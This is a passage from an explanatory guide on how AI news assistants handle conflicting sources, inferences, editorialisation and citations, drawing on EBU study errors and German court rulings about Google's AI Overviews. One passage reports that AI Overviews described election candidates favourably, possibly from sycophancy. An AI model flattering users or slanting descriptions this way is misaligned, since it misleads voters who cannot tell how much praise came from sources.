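| Why the articles differ | Example | What the answer should give |
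|---|---|---|
| They date from different times | Floods in Rwanda had killed 109 people in one report and 129 in another | The date of the figure |
| They count different things | Putin had led Russia for 25 years, but for four of them he was prime minister | A definition of what the figure counts |
| Their speakers dispute the facts | Organisers put a crowd at 15,000 and police at about 7,000 | Both speakers |
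| One article is wrong | Hurricane Otis hit land with a force of 5 on the Richter scale | The preferred version and the reason for preferring it |

It isn't always obvious which reason applies. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, suggest asking whether one person could reasonably agree with all the sources. If so, the sources are probably describing different things, and the answer should combine them without presenting a debate. When they searched for "When did Toyota first come?", the search snippets gave 1933, 1937 and 1955. The full articles tied these dates to different events in the company's history. An assistant that reads only short passages could easily report a dispute that doesn't exist.

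Perplexity wrongly told the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT that Putin had been president for 25 years. LRT's evaluator thought the error might have come from a source that said loosely that he had ruled for 25 years. The figure would have been correct if Perplexity had written that he had been in power as president or prime minister for that long.

### Dating claims

News articles use the present tense for things that soon stop being true. When the BBC asked Copilot about bird flu, Copilot answered that "a vaccine trial is underway in Oxford" and cited a BBC article from 2006. The article may well have been accurate when the BBC published it. If Copilot had written "In 2006, the BBC reported a vaccine trial in Oxford", readers would have seen that the information was nearly 20 years old.

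In June 2025 Copilot told Ukraine's Suspilne that two NASA astronauts were expected back on Earth in February. An assistant should therefore treat words such as "current", "underway" and "expected" as claims about the day the article was published, and either confirm them with a newer source or attach a date.

The date has to be when the statement was made, which may differ from the date on the page. Suppose the regional paper in the warehouse example had reprinted article A late on Tuesday, after article E was published. An assistant that sorted the articles by publication time would then mistake the police count of two, from Monday noon, for the latest death toll.

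#### The Myanmar earthquake

In the EBU study, 47% of answers about the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue other than sourcing. Both dates and definitions caused problems. Several assistants mentioned an early United States Geological Survey estimate of 10,000 to 100,000 deaths. Perplexity told the Italian broadcaster Rai that these figures "have not been officially confirmed". This wording suggests a death count awaiting confirmation, but the figures were an estimate made in the immediate aftermath.

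Gemini told Spain's RTVE that the agency had initially estimated the toll could exceed 10,000. This is closer, but it leaves out the probability. RTVE's evaluator said the answer should have given the forecast model's 35% probability that the toll was between 10,000 and 100,000. Readers can then see that the model's probability of a toll outside that range was 65%. Once an official count exists, most answers can leave the forecast out.

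### Two, three or four dead

The warehouse articles give three death tolls, which the assistant could present in different ways.

| Form | Wording | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Latest figure | "Four people have died, the city said on Tuesday." | Doesn't explain the lower figures a reader may have seen |
| Range | "Between two and four people died." | Implies that the toll may still be two |
| Dated sequence | "Police counted two dead at noon on Monday, a hospital reported three that evening, and the city reported four on Tuesday." | Takes longer to reach the current figure |

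Ye and colleagues instruct models to give only the new figure, so that readers don't confuse it with the old one. Cattan and colleagues put the latest information first but allow the answer to acknowledge older figures. When someone simply asks what happened, the best answer gives the latest figure and says who stated it and when. It is worth including the earlier figures in order if the user asks how the toll changed or mentions having read that two people died.

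A range suits counts that are still in dispute. Every Casualty's *How do casualty recorders deal with disagreement between sources?* describes how people who document deaths choose between using the source they consider most reliable and giving a range from the lowest count to the highest. If the police and the city had given different totals on Tuesday night, "three or four" would have been a fair summary. According to Every Casualty's *Rules that casualty recorders apply to assigning status*, some recorders settle disagreements about whether a victim was a civilian by following the majority of sources. An assistant shouldn't do this with articles unless it checks that they are independent, because otherwise it would count each reprint as a separate source.

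A later death toll can be lower than an earlier one. BBC guidance in the Leveson exhibits tells journalists to treat death tolls in major incidents with caution because initial reports can be too high. IPSO, a British press regulator, asks journalists who report a number of deaths how they know the figure. The warehouse answer can't fully meet that test, because the hospital may have counted only people who died there and the city may have counted everyone. If the answer names each body, readers at least know that three organisations did the counting.

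The answer cited A as well as E for "four people died", although A reports two deaths. A reader who opens A can't tell whether the assistant or the news agency made the mistake. The agency could lose that reader's trust even though its early report was accurate. In the dated sequence, A is a good citation because it supports "Police counted two dead at noon on Monday".

### Naming both sides of a dispute

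When the organisers and the police both count a crowd on the same day, comparing dates won't settle its size. The BBC guidance tells journalists to avoid news agencies' crowd estimates, because the BBC wasn't there and can't defend the figures if readers challenge them. It recommends attributing numbers only to the police and the organisers, and using both where possible. The rule suits an assistant well, because it is never there either. Averaging the two counts would be worse than choosing one, because nobody had claimed the resulting figure of 11,000.

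When SVT asked Perplexity about Ukraine and NATO, the answer blurred the two sides' positions. Perplexity wrote that Ukraine couldn't join during a war and that Ukraine's potential membership was a reason for Russia's invasion. Moscow has used the second claim to justify the invasion, so a reader could mistake one side's justification for agreed background. Starting each claim with the government or official who made it would have fixed this.

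Answers sometimes include only one side of a dispute. Copilot cited an article about a Czech radio debate on China's exports but gave only one of the two opposing views. It also told Radio-Canada, as fact, that the United States was imposing tariffs equivalent to those of its trading partners. This was the White House's explanation, and several economists had refuted it. If an answer relies on one party's account of its own policy, the assistant should name the party and search for responses to that account before writing.

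### When one article is wrong

A French-language article mistakenly rated Hurricane Otis on the Richter scale, which measures earthquakes. A Bulgarian article correctly put the storm in category 5 on the hurricane scale. Ye and colleagues tell models to correct such errors using other reports or common knowledge. That works for the Richter scale error, but common knowledge is unreliable for breaking news, because a model could replace a new fact with an old one from its training.

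Cattan and colleagues want the assistant to disregard inaccurate sources. In one of their examples, a source says the fifth season of *Prison Break* was released on May 30, 2017, but that was the date of its last episode. The season had started on April 4. One model said that the season "premiered" on April 4 and "was released" on May 30, as if these were two separate events. Here the assistant can just give April 4.

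If the error concerns deaths or blame, readers may already have seen it, so the assistant should explain its choice. Suppose a sixth article reported 40 deaths in the warehouse fire. The assistant could write, "One site reports 40 deaths and names no source, but the city said on Tuesday that four people had died." Readers could then check that the site names no source and when the city gave its figure, which they couldn't do if the answer only said "according to more reliable reports."

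### How well models handle conflicting sources

Research on this problem began well before AI assistants. An early paper, *Summarizing Reports on Evolving Events*, separated differences between sources from changes over time within each source. *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights* (2023) had models summarise only the points where news articles differed. Newer studies test whether a model can recognise what kind of conflict the reports contain and respond suitably.

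Cattan and colleagues assembled 458 questions, with an average of 9.2 search results each, and had experts label the type of conflict. They compared an ordinary prompt, a two-step method in which the model predicted the type before answering, and a version in which they gave the model the experts' label. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash, in its "thinking" mode, handled each type as the researchers thought it should.

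| Type of conflict | Ordinary prompt | Model predicts the type first | Model receives the correct type |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Compatible answers about different things | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Outdated or false information | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |

Predicting the type doubled the success rate on conflicting opinions but slightly lowered it when the sources agreed. With the ordinary prompt, the sources supported about 96% of this model's factual sentences, so checking citations alone would have missed most of the failures. A Gemini model did the scoring, and its scores matched human judgements in 89% of a sample of 100. The experts found misinformation in only five of the 458 cases, but the researchers had chosen the questions to produce conflicts, so this proportion doesn't measure how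 often news articles are wrong.

*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test of seven models on 5,781 examples. On conflicts over time, the best model, GPT-5, was right 68.0% of the time, even though the researchers had added explicit dates to many of the statements. They also found that models favoured whatever evidence came first. When Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, summarised about three texts on people or things that shared a name, the first text accounted for 69% of the measured influence on the summary, compared with an even share of about a third. If newer assistants have the same bias, the order of the search results could affect which death toll they report.

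Repetition can have a similar effect. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on pairs of tables about fictional people, places and things. The tables in each pair differed in one detail and came from different invented sources. Models generally favored government agencies most, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. But when a social media user's table appeared twice, all 13 models switched to favoring it over the government's, with an average shift of about 30 points. Putting two users' names on a single table shifted preferences by only about 6 points, so the models were responding more to repeated text than to the number of people behind it.

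This matters for news because reprints repeat the same text. In the warehouse example, A and B both report two deaths, and only E reports four. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped but usually wasn't enough. Extra training reduced the effect in one small model by up to 79.2%. Removing reprints before the model reads the articles would be simpler, although Schuster and colleagues warn that this is harder with real articles than with identical tables. Their models had to pick an answer without reasoning step by step, so current assistants may do better.

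Real searches often combine several of these problems. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) tested systems on a mix of ambiguous questions, false information and irrelevant documents. The best standard system scored only 32.60 for exactly matching the correct answers. Having several copies of a model debate the documents improved the results, but they still fell well short of a perfect score, especially when one answer had far more documents supporting it than another.

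### False balance and false consensus

Naming disagreements can make weak claims look strong. If an answer gives one sentence to a well-documented finding and one to a bare denial, readers may think the evidence is evenly split. Journalists call this false balance. The toolkit counts it as a failure, along with false consensus, in which an answer hides a real disagreement.

False consensus seems to have been the more common problem in 2025. In *DeepTRACE*, Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked AI search tools debate questions whose wording favoured one side, and counted an answer as one-sided if it didn't include statements both for and against. Even in "deep research" modes, which search for longer and write reports, 54.7% of GPT-5's answers were one-sided, as were 63.1% of YouChat's and 94.8% of Copilot's. The measure is crude, because an answer with one token sentence for the other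 side would pass, and a one-sided answer is sometimes right. Still, one-sided answers would have to be right very often to explain Copilot's rate.

AI answers can also claim a consensus that the assistant hasn't found. A Gemini answer to the BBC stated that the "current expert consensus from the BBC News and other health authorities" was that bird flu posed a very low risk to people, which wrongly treats the BBC as a health authority. Perplexity found nothing on the website of Georgia's public broadcaster about Elon Musk making a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the site, he hadn't made one. The

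 claim that "experts agree" needs a source that has assessed what experts think, and five articles that don't mention a disagreement don't meet that standard. The missing view may be in another language. Ye and colleagues found that two older models drew more on English and Spanish articles than on those in Hindi, Greek or Hebrew.

Attribution can also reduce false balance if it shows the evidence for each side's claim. In the sprinkler dispute, neither the union official nor the owner has produced a document, so a sentence that names both is fair. If an inspection report turned up, the answer could say, "An April inspection report lists the sprinklers as switched off. The owner denies this." This still includes the owner's reply to a serious accusation, but readers can see that only the accusation is backed by a record.

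Drawing equally on every source is therefore a poor goal for news answers. Yang and colleagues score summaries on how equally they draw on their sources, which makes sense for their test because they treat all its sources as equally valid. For the warehouse fire, the same method would give a higher score to an answer that gave as much weight to the outdated article A and its reprint as to E. *Answer Bubbles* (2026), an audit of five search systems, found sharp differences in how selectively they used the pages they cited, but its measures don't show whether a page deserved more space or less.

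An assistant can leave out many disagreements, such as differences in rounding and figures that nobody still defends. It should report a dispute when choosing one side would change what readers believe about a death, a danger or someone's responsibility. If the sources don't settle the matter, the answer should say so. A BBC evaluator in the EBU study complained that AI summaries fail to do this. For the warehouse, one more sentence would be enough: "None of the articles establishes whether the sprinklers were working."

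## Separating reported facts from the model's inferences

The warehouse answer ends by claiming that the failed sprinklers made the fire deadlier. Nobody in the five articles said that the sprinklers affected the number of deaths, so this claim is an inference, meaning a claim that the model derived or added and that no source states.

Inferences can be useful to readers, such as when one article gives a toll of two, another gives four, and the answer adds that the figure doubled. But if an answer states an inference in the same way as the reporting around it, with the same links, readers will credit or blame an outlet for something its journalists never wrote.

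### The "according to" test

You can catch most inferences by checking whether a sentence would be true with "according to" and the cited source in front of it. Rashkin and colleagues based their definition of support on the same phrase, and it can also show which words the model added.

When ZDF asked how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs, Perplexity answered that he had used "his own, politically motivated formula" and cited two ZDF articles. According to the EBU, neither article described the formula this way. It would therefore be false to write "According to ZDF, Trump used a politically motivated formula." The sentence might be accurate without "politically motivated", so an answer should either cite a source for those two words or omit them.

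The name after "according to" has to be that of the speaker or outlet that vouches for the claim. A sentence that depends on two articles has to cite both.

If the cited articles report what a sentence says, an ordinary citation is enough. If they don't report it but it follows from them by steps the answer can show, the answer should mark the sentence as an inference. If it doesn't follow from them either, the assistant has to find a source that supports the sentence or leave it out.

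### Seven kinds of addition

How much a citation can do for an inference depends on what the model added.

| Addition | Example | Is a citation to the articles honest? | How to word it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | The reported toll doubled | Yes, if it covers every number used | Give the numbers, then the result |
| Comparison | The city's count is the highest of the three | Yes, if the articles cover everything compared | Name the things compared |
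| Generalisation | "Many experts" hold a view | Only for the experts in the articles | Name or count them |
| Causal link | The sprinklers made the fire deadlier | Only if a source made the link | Name who made it, or give the events with dates |
| Conclusion from silence | An outlet didn't report something, so it didn't happen | No | "A search of these articles found nothing on..." |
| Evaluation | A method is "flawed" | Only if a source made the judgement | Name who made it, or cut it |
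| Background from training | The year the warehouse opened | No, unless a cited page gives it | Find and cite a page, or leave it out |

Arithmetic is the safest of these because a reader can repeat the calculation, so "According to A and E, the reported toll doubled" passes the test.

Comparisons are riskier because a single word can make one. In late May 2025, Radio-Canada got an answer from ChatGPT that Trump's trade war was targeting mainly Canada and Mexico, while VRT in Belgium got one from Perplexity that it was mainly aimed at the European Union. "Mainly" ranks some targets above the rest, and the two rankings can't both be right. Each assistant was asked to use one national broadcaster's coverage, which probably gave most space to the tariffs that affected its own audience. Writing "The tariffs target Canada and Mexico, among others" would have avoided the ranking.

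Unsupported generalisations are often plurals. Gemini told the German broadcaster ARD that "many experts" and ARD's news programme *Tagesschau* considered it no longer possible to halt climate change completely. The answer named only a few organisations and no individual experts. An assistant that has found two experts should name them instead of referring to "many experts".

Causal inferences are the most damaging kind in news, because naming a cause often means assigning blame. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* gives two examples. In an answer to ZDF, Copilot implied that the public reaction to Elon Musk's alleged Nazi salute had led to his resignation as an adviser to Trump. Copilot offered no evidence for this, and the toolkit found none in the public record. ChatGPT told Radio-Canada that an escalation of tariffs had caused a stock market crash in April 2025. Radio-Canada's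 evaluator objected that the turmoil had resulted from the April 2 announcement of "reciprocal" tariffs, not from the escalation between Washington and its North American partners.

A sentence can still suggest a cause after the word "caused" is removed. For example, "Musk resigned after a public outcry" suggests to most readers that the outcry led to his resignation. If no source connects two events, the assistant can put them in separate sentences with their dates, or leave out the one that the user didn't ask about.

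#### Silence read as denial

An AI model can mistake a lack of coverage for a report that something didn't happen. When Georgia's public broadcaster, GPB, asked Perplexity about Musk's alleged salute, Perplexity found nothing about it on GPB's website, 1tv.ge, but presented a denial as "according to 1tv.ge".

GPB called the conclusion "a logical error". The premise may have been true, but the conclusion also depends on two assumptions. The first is that the search would have found any coverage that existed. That was doubtful, since GPB also complained that few of the assistants consistently used its site even when asked to, and that most fell back on English-language summaries. The second is that GPB would have reported the gesture if it had happened, but a broadcaster can skip a foreign story for many reasons.

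The "according to" test easily catches this error, because Perplexity itself wrote "according to" and the attribution was false. An accurate answer would have been "A search of 1tv.ge found no article about the gesture", followed by what other outlets had reported. That sentence makes a claim about the search, and the assistant is responsible for it.

The absence of a detail can be good evidence when the source is supposed to be complete. If a city publishes a full list of the victims of a fire and a person's name isn't on it, that person probably wasn't a victim. News coverage is rarely meant to be complete, so an omission from it is usually weaker evidence.

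#### Background that no article contains

When the Swiss broadcaster SRF asked whether Viktor Orbán was a dictator, ChatGPT answered that the European Union had repeatedly raised concerns about the rule of law in Hungary. But the SRF article it cited described the EU as reluctant to criticise Hungary. The model seems to have drawn the claim from general knowledge and attached the nearest available page, though an outsider can't be sure. A reader who trusted the link would think SRF had reported the opposite of what it did.

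When Radio France asked Gemini whether Trump could run for a third term, the answer treated his re-election as hypothetical, months after he had won the 2024 election. Gemini's background knowledge was apparently out of date.

Background information needs a cited source even when it is correct. In an analysis for The New York Times, the AI company Oumi found that the linked sources did not support 56% of the correct answers in Google's AI Overviews (reported in The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). Some of those answers may have come from the model's training and others from pages that Google didn't link, but in either case readers can't use the links to check them.

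### Opinion stated as fact

An assistant can also present an opinion as fact without inferring anything, by leaving out the name of the person who held it. In the EBU study, 6% of answers had significant problems with separating opinion from fact. The rate was 6% to 8% for each of the four assistants, but it ranged from 1% to 17% across broadcasters. Some of that range may reflect how strictly each newsroom judged the answers.

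When Czech Radio asked Copilot what NATO does, for example, its answer presented the politician Alexandr Vondra's praise of the alliance as fact. The evaluator wrote that the assistant "takes quotes from the interviewee and transforms them into facts".

The "according to" test catches this only if it names whoever made the claim. "According to Czech Radio, NATO provides the best guarantees" is false because the broadcaster only published the interview, but the sentence becomes true if Alexandr Vondra's name replaces Czech Radio's. Naming him also makes the sentence look less useful. Someone who asks what NATO does wants to know about collective defence, and an answer could leave out one politician's praise.

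### Judgements that seem to come from the outlet

The EBU separately rated a related fault, editorialisation, in which an assistant adds words that imply a point of view and were not in the source. Evaluators found 141 significant cases in the 2,221 answers that referred to the participating broadcaster's content, also 6%. Gemini had the highest rate, 11% of its 568 such answers. That works out to about 62 cases, which leaves a rate of about 5% for the other three assistants together.

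The two 6% figures can't be added to make 12%, because they have different denominators and one answer can count towards both. Neither figure measures inference in general, because the second covers only judgements that readers might attribute to the broadcaster, and the study counted false causes and faulty logic under accuracy.

Many of the added judgements were only a word or two long. ChatGPT, citing RTBF, wrote that Trump had often used "simplistic, even flawed" methods to set tariffs, but RTBF had used neither word. In an answer to the Dutch broadcaster NOS, ChatGPT described "positive steps" against climate change. NOS pointed out that a measure one person sees as progress may look inadequate or harmful to another. Many readers would agree with both descriptions, so it is easy to overlook that ChatGPT added them.

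The phrase "positive steps" had no citation, but NOS thought readers would attribute it to NOS because most of the other sources in the answer were from NOS.

The same thing happened to Radio France on a larger scale. ChatGPT ended an answer about the tariffs by saying that Trump had justified them with "exaggerated figures" and a "controversial calculation method", and that his protectionist approach had drawn fierce criticism at home and abroad. It cited no source for this. Since the rest of the answer drew almost entirely on Radio France, readers could easily have taken the judgment for Radio France's own.

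When a sentence has no citation, readers are therefore more likely to assume that the earlier sources still apply than that the assistant is giving its own view, much as they do when a newspaper reporter names a source once and carries on. The assistant could have attributed the verdict by naming the economists or governments that criticised the tariffs and stating their objections. It could also have left out the final sentence. Models often seem to end with a summary, which seldom adds anything except judgement to a short news answer.

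AI answers have continued to add evaluation since the 2025 models. In July 2026 AlgorithmWatch, a non-governmental organisation, ran almost 4,500 searches about three German state elections. It found that Google's AI Overviews often described candidates' positions in positive rather than neutral terms, according to *Informationsroulette bei den Landtagswahlen*, an article on the news site netzpolitik.org. AlgorithmWatch thinks the cause may be sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with whoever is asking. Readers can mistake praise of a candidate's housing plan for neutral description, and a voter comparing two candidates has no way to tell how much of the praise came from the sources.

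### Repairing claims 7 and 8

Claim 7 in the warehouse answer is "The death toll doubled as crews searched." The arithmetic is right if both counts covered the same thing, but it should read "The *reported* death toll doubled", because all four people may have been dead by noon on Monday, when the police knew of only two.

"As crews searched" is a causal link disguised as a time. It invites the reader to picture crews finding two more bodies, but no article gives a reason for the increase. Two injured people could have died in hospital, or the city could have included someone whom the police had left out. A repaired version would be:

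> The reported death toll doubled, from two in a police count on Monday to four in a city count on Tuesday. None of the five articles gives a reason for the increase.

The first sentence cites A for the police count and E for the city's. The second can't have an ordinary citation because it is inferred from what the articles leave out. It doesn't overstate the evidence, since it covers only the five named articles and makes no claim about the fire itself. The answer needs this sentence only if readers would otherwise assume their own reason.

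Claim 8, "The failed sprinklers made the fire deadlier", is harder to repair. "Failed" suggests a malfunction, but the union official said only that the sprinklers had been off since March, which the owner denies. "Deadlier" implies a comparison with a hypothetical fire in which the sprinklers worked and fewer people died. Only someone who had investigated how the fire spread and where the victims were could support that comparison. The sentence is also close to an accusation that the owner caused deaths.

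Softening the claim to "may have made the fire deadlier" would still mislead readers, who would reasonably assume that an investigator suspected this, when it was only the model's inference. The assistant should delete the claim instead. If a user asks whether the sprinklers made a difference, it could answer that no article reports a finding on this, then cite a fire-safety body on what sprinklers generally do. That keeps general knowledge about sprinklers separate from claims about this fire.

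### Ways of marking an inference

Under the toolkit, assistants should make clear when they add their own views or judgement, and should avoid adding any that could undermine trust in an organisation cited elsewhere in the answer. The toolkit doesn't specify how they should do this.

Wording is the most robust way to mark an inference, because a phrase such as "from the two counts" or "none of the articles gives a reason" stays with the sentence when someone copies it into a message or hears it on a smart speaker. The wording has to make clear who is making the inference. "This suggests" and "it appears that" don't, because a journalist or an official could equally have written them. "By this assistant's calculation" is clumsy but unambiguous. Such phrases make an answer longer, and one that explained every small step would be tiresome to read.

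Longer reasoning works better in a separate paragraph. Many newspapers label analysis so that readers can tell it from news, and an assistant could do the same with a heading such as "The assistant's analysis, not from the articles". This suits questions like "What does this mean for the election?", where the user is asking for an inference. The heading is essential because the Radio France verdict was already in effect a separate paragraph, and readers could not tell from its position that it was the assistant's inference. A separate paragraph suits arithmetic badly because it moves the result away from the numbers.

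A company could instead mark every inferred sentence with a visual label, such as shading or an icon. Labels are quick to take in and add no words, but they disappear when someone copies the text. They also imply that any unlabeled sentence is reported fact. If the system misses one inference in ten, readers will trust that one more than they would have in an answer without labels.

A rule forbidding all inference would be the simplest to state and check, and it would have prevented almost every error in this section. But it would also stop an assistant from adding two numbers, or from pointing out that five articles leave a question open, which is often the most useful thing it can tell a reader.

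A partial ban on the model's own inferences seems best. An assistant answering a news question should state causes, blame or praise only when it can attribute them to a source. It can do arithmetic and simple comparisons if it shows the inputs. More ambitious inferences should appear only when the user asks for them, and in a labelled paragraph. These limits reflect how much harm each kind of inference can do and how easily a reader can check it. The EBU study doesn't show whether readers would notice these attributions and labels, because its evaluators rated answers and did not test what readers understood.

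#### Paraphrase as inference

Every paraphrase is arguably partly an inference. Changing "four fatalities" to "four people died" requires inferring that the two mean the same, and there is no sharp line between that inference and one the source wouldn't support.

A sentence passes the test if a reader of the source would accept it, so the test doesn't need a sharp line between paraphrase and inference. Gemini wrote in an answer to LRT that Trump's tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to certain goods, "including fentanyl-related items". The White House page it cited described the tariffs as punishment for the two countries' failure to act on fentanyl trafficking. One could call this a bad paraphrase or a false inference about how fentanyl and the tariffs were connected, but it fails the test either way. If careful readers of a source would disagree about whether to accept a sentence, the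 assistant can quote the source or keep closer to its wording.

#### What a model knows about its own sentences

A more serious difficulty is that a model may be unable to identify which of its statements it inferred, because ordinary text generation does not record this. If someone asks the model afterwards, its reply is also generated text and may be no more reliable than the original answer.

A separate program or a person can compare each finished sentence with the retrieved articles and mark whatever they don't support, without relying on the model's account of itself. This checks whether the articles support a sentence, not where the model got it, so a fact remembered from training will pass if a cited page also contains it. A reported claim may fail because the software cut off the passage that supported it, but an unnecessary label does much less harm than presenting a guess as news.

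### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

German courts have begun to decide who is legally responsible when a model's inference is false and damaging. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), granted a preliminary injunction against Google over two AI Overviews.

Two related Munich publishing companies had brought the case. In January 2026, someone searched for the name of their online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. One overview began, "Yes, [company] is known for dubious business practices" (The Decoder's translation). The overviews then listed features of the supposed scam and advised readers what to do about it. They also linked the publishers to other companies with which, according to a sworn statement, the publishers had no connection. The first source listed, a law firm's warning about a different business,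 didn't mention the publishers.

German law distinguishes between a direct interferer, whose own conduct causes the harm, and an indirect one, who contributes to harm caused by someone else. Search engines have usually counted as indirect. They have to act only once someone alerts them to an obvious violation, because they help people find other people's pages.

The court held Google directly liable because it regarded the overviews as Google's own statements. It noted that they answered the question in their own words and structure and, above all, that they contained claims that appeared in none of the linked results. Google had introduced the AI, and nobody else could influence its algorithms. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, says the court treated the overview as authorship rather than retrieval.

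Google argued that the links showed readers where the information came from, and that people knew they shouldn't trust AI answers blindly. The court replied that someone who makes a statement is normally still liable for it even if readers could disprove it by further research. German courts already apply this principle to front pages and online teasers that readers can understand without reading on. The judges added that the feature would lose much of its value if everyone had to check every link.

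They also saw a gap in the law. The publishers couldn't sue the owners of the linked sites, who had never made the false statements, so if Google were liable only for obvious violations, there might be nobody to sue. Attribution raises the same problem outside court, because a link on an unsupported inference points readers to someone who isn't responsible for it and hides the responsibility of the company whose model made it.

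#### How far the judgment goes

The judgment is narrower than some of the headlines suggested. The judges considered whether Google's duty to check a statement might begin only after a complaint, but they didn't have to decide because the publishers had complained by email and through Google's online form. The judges wrote that Google could then have compared the overview with the pages behind it, but it had not done so. That comparison is much the same as the "according to" test.

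The publishers also lost on a claim about their working with a debt collector, because they hadn't shown it was false. The court refused to ban a claim that they sold subscriptions in a dubious way, because it appeared in neither overview and was at most a conclusion that readers might draw. In Germany, a claim made "between the lines" can be unlawful only if it is a claim of fact and readers are practically forced to infer it. Copilot's hint about Musk's resignation would probably not meet that test, so the editorial standard for implied causes has to be stricter than the legal one.

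The court classed the line about dubious business practices as an opinion, but that didn't protect Google either. The court found that the opinion rested on false facts, and gave it less weight because it came from an algorithm and didn't express anyone's conviction. The heading "Overview with AI" didn't help, since the text itself gave no hint that it might be unreliable. A general AI label is therefore a poor substitute for marking the specific sentence the model inferred. It is unknown whether clearly marking that sentence would have changed the result.

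#### Appeal, settlement and other courts

The ruling came from urgent proceedings and was provisional. The law firm article *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* explains that Google had a month to appeal and that full proceedings would normally follow unless it accepted the order as final. Google told reporters that it disagreed and would appeal, and that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors", according to The Star's *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026). The parties settled before a higher court could rule, according to Search Engine Journal's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (2026), which cites The Decoder. Xataka's *Alemania pone en aprietos el Modo IA de Google* reports that neither Google nor the publisher would say whether the settlement involved a payment.

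A court in Aachen followed the Munich reasoning on 24 September 2026. Google's AI Mode, a chatbot version of its search, had told users that a doctor who had recently left a hospital had been convicted of sexual assault. The case was real but concerned another man. The model had inferred that the two men were the same person, which is an easy mistake when an answer combines articles about people with similar jobs. Putting "according to" and a source in front of the claim would have exposed the mistake, because none of the news articles Google linked named the doctor. Google had reviewed the doctor's complaint and declined to act. The court issued its order without first hearing from Google, which can still challenge it.

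A Hamburg court had ruled similarly in September 2025, in a case about an AI overview that attributed invented customer complaints to a company. etailment's *Google-KI-Übersicht* (2026) reports that the court attributed the overview directly to Google. The court required Google to act once the person affected had shown specifically that a claim was false, but did not make it liable for every error.

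In early June 2026 a Berlin court disagreed with the Munich judges. It treated AI Overviews as another form of search result, for which Google is only indirectly liable, according to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* (2026). A perfume company had objected to overviews that named its brands beside links to cheaper imitations. Search Engine Journal points out that the Berlin overview accurately repeated what other sites had published, whereas the Munich and Aachen answers made connections that appeared in no source. The courts describe the product in incompatible ways, but the results fit the distinction between reported claims and inferences fairly well.

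Germany's Federal Court of Justice may have to choose between these views. Vetrugno notes that in May 2026 a higher regional court in Hamm, applying unfair-competition law, reached a result similar to Munich's and allowed an appeal.

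## Showing sources so that readers can check them

An answer can attribute every claim correctly and still be too much trouble to check. Journalists who checked answers for the EBU study reported that a single one could take several hours. Most readers will spend only a few seconds on an answer, so the evidence has to be close to the sentence they are reading.

### Five formats compared

Claim 3 in the warehouse answer is a good test because it cites the right article but is still wrong. According to the answer, the fire chief ruled out arson, but article A quotes him as having "no sign so far" of it. The table shows how a reader would discover the error in each format.

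| Format | What the reader gets | Work needed to find the error |
|---|---|---|
| Name in the sentence | "The fire chief told a news agency" | Search for the agency's article, open it and find the quotation |
| Numbered link | "[1]" after the claim | Open A, find the quotation and compare |
| Hover card | A small box with the passage from A, when the pointer rests on the citation | Read one sentence |
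| Source panel | A list of four headlines beside the answer | Guess which article is relevant, open it, find the quotation and compare |
| Spoken answer | No links | Remember the claim, then search for it later |

Naming a source in the sentence does little to help readers check a claim, but it is the only one of these methods that informs readers who don't check. They can see from "the fire chief said" whose word they are taking.

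*Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes ordinary citation markers as "low-scent". The term comes from research that compares people looking for information to animals looking for food, where scent means the clues a link gives about what it leads to. A marker like "[1]" gives almost no clues. A label such as "Fire chief, Monday noon" takes up more room, but it might make someone reading on Tuesday night wonder whether the chief has said anything since.

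The hover card takes the least work, but on phones, which have no pointer, the reader has to tap. The card also has to show the article's real text, which a model doesn't reliably supply. In a tool that Kambhamettu and colleagues built to display source passages, the model's excerpts were not always verbatim. Giving the model the full text and asking for exact wording reduced the problem.

A source panel is a poor way to check a single claim, but it quickly shows what the whole answer is based on. If it includes dates, a reader can see that two of the four articles cited for the warehouse fire are from Monday. However, people have to go looking for the panel. In the EBU study, Sweden's SVT complained that none of the four assistants put sources "front and centre", which it thought amounted to discouraging people from checking. Gemini also kept changing its format, according to Germany's ARD,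 so its users couldn't learn where to look.

In a spoken answer, the attribution has to be in the sentence, as in "The city said on Tuesday that four people had died." The assistant could also send the links to the listener's phone. Some voice assistants repeat falsehoods. NewsGuard tested three of them with 20 false claims, as reported in The Decoder's *ChatGPT and Gemini voice bots are easy to trick into spreading falsehoods*. ChatGPT and Gemini each repeated the false claims 5% of the time when asked neutral questions. With leading questions, ChatGPT repeated them 10% of the time and Gemini 20%. Amazon's Alexa+ repeated none of the claims.

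Written answers probably work best when they name the speaker in the sentence and show the passage, outlet and date on a card. The panel can list every source for readers who want it.

### Links that readers can't use

All of this assumes that the link leads to a page the reader can open and understand.

A paywalled article may be the best source for a claim, and the EBU accepts that citing one can be appropriate, but most readers can't check it. Linking to a free rewrite instead would deprive the original outlet of credit, so the assistant should keep the link, mark it as needing a subscription and add a free source for the same statement if there is one. For the death toll in the warehouse fire, that could be the city's announcement. A card quoting the relevant sentence from the article would also help, if the publisher allows it.

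Links to home pages are harder to excuse. Ukraine's Suspilne found that assistants cited front pages and tag pages (lists of articles on one topic), which it said made the information almost impossible to verify. Perplexity gave VRT nine links about the Gulf of Mexico, and the first two went to the broadcaster's news home page and a general page about its news service. Copilot told a user of Belgium's RTBF to consult RTBF for more on bird flu, but linked to a page of Bing search results. Front pages change through the day, so a claim may be gone by the time the reader looks for it. Software could catch many of these links from the address alone.

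Some links go to pages that never existed. Norway's NRK worried that, on polarising topics, a dead link to its site might make readers think it had quietly removed an article.

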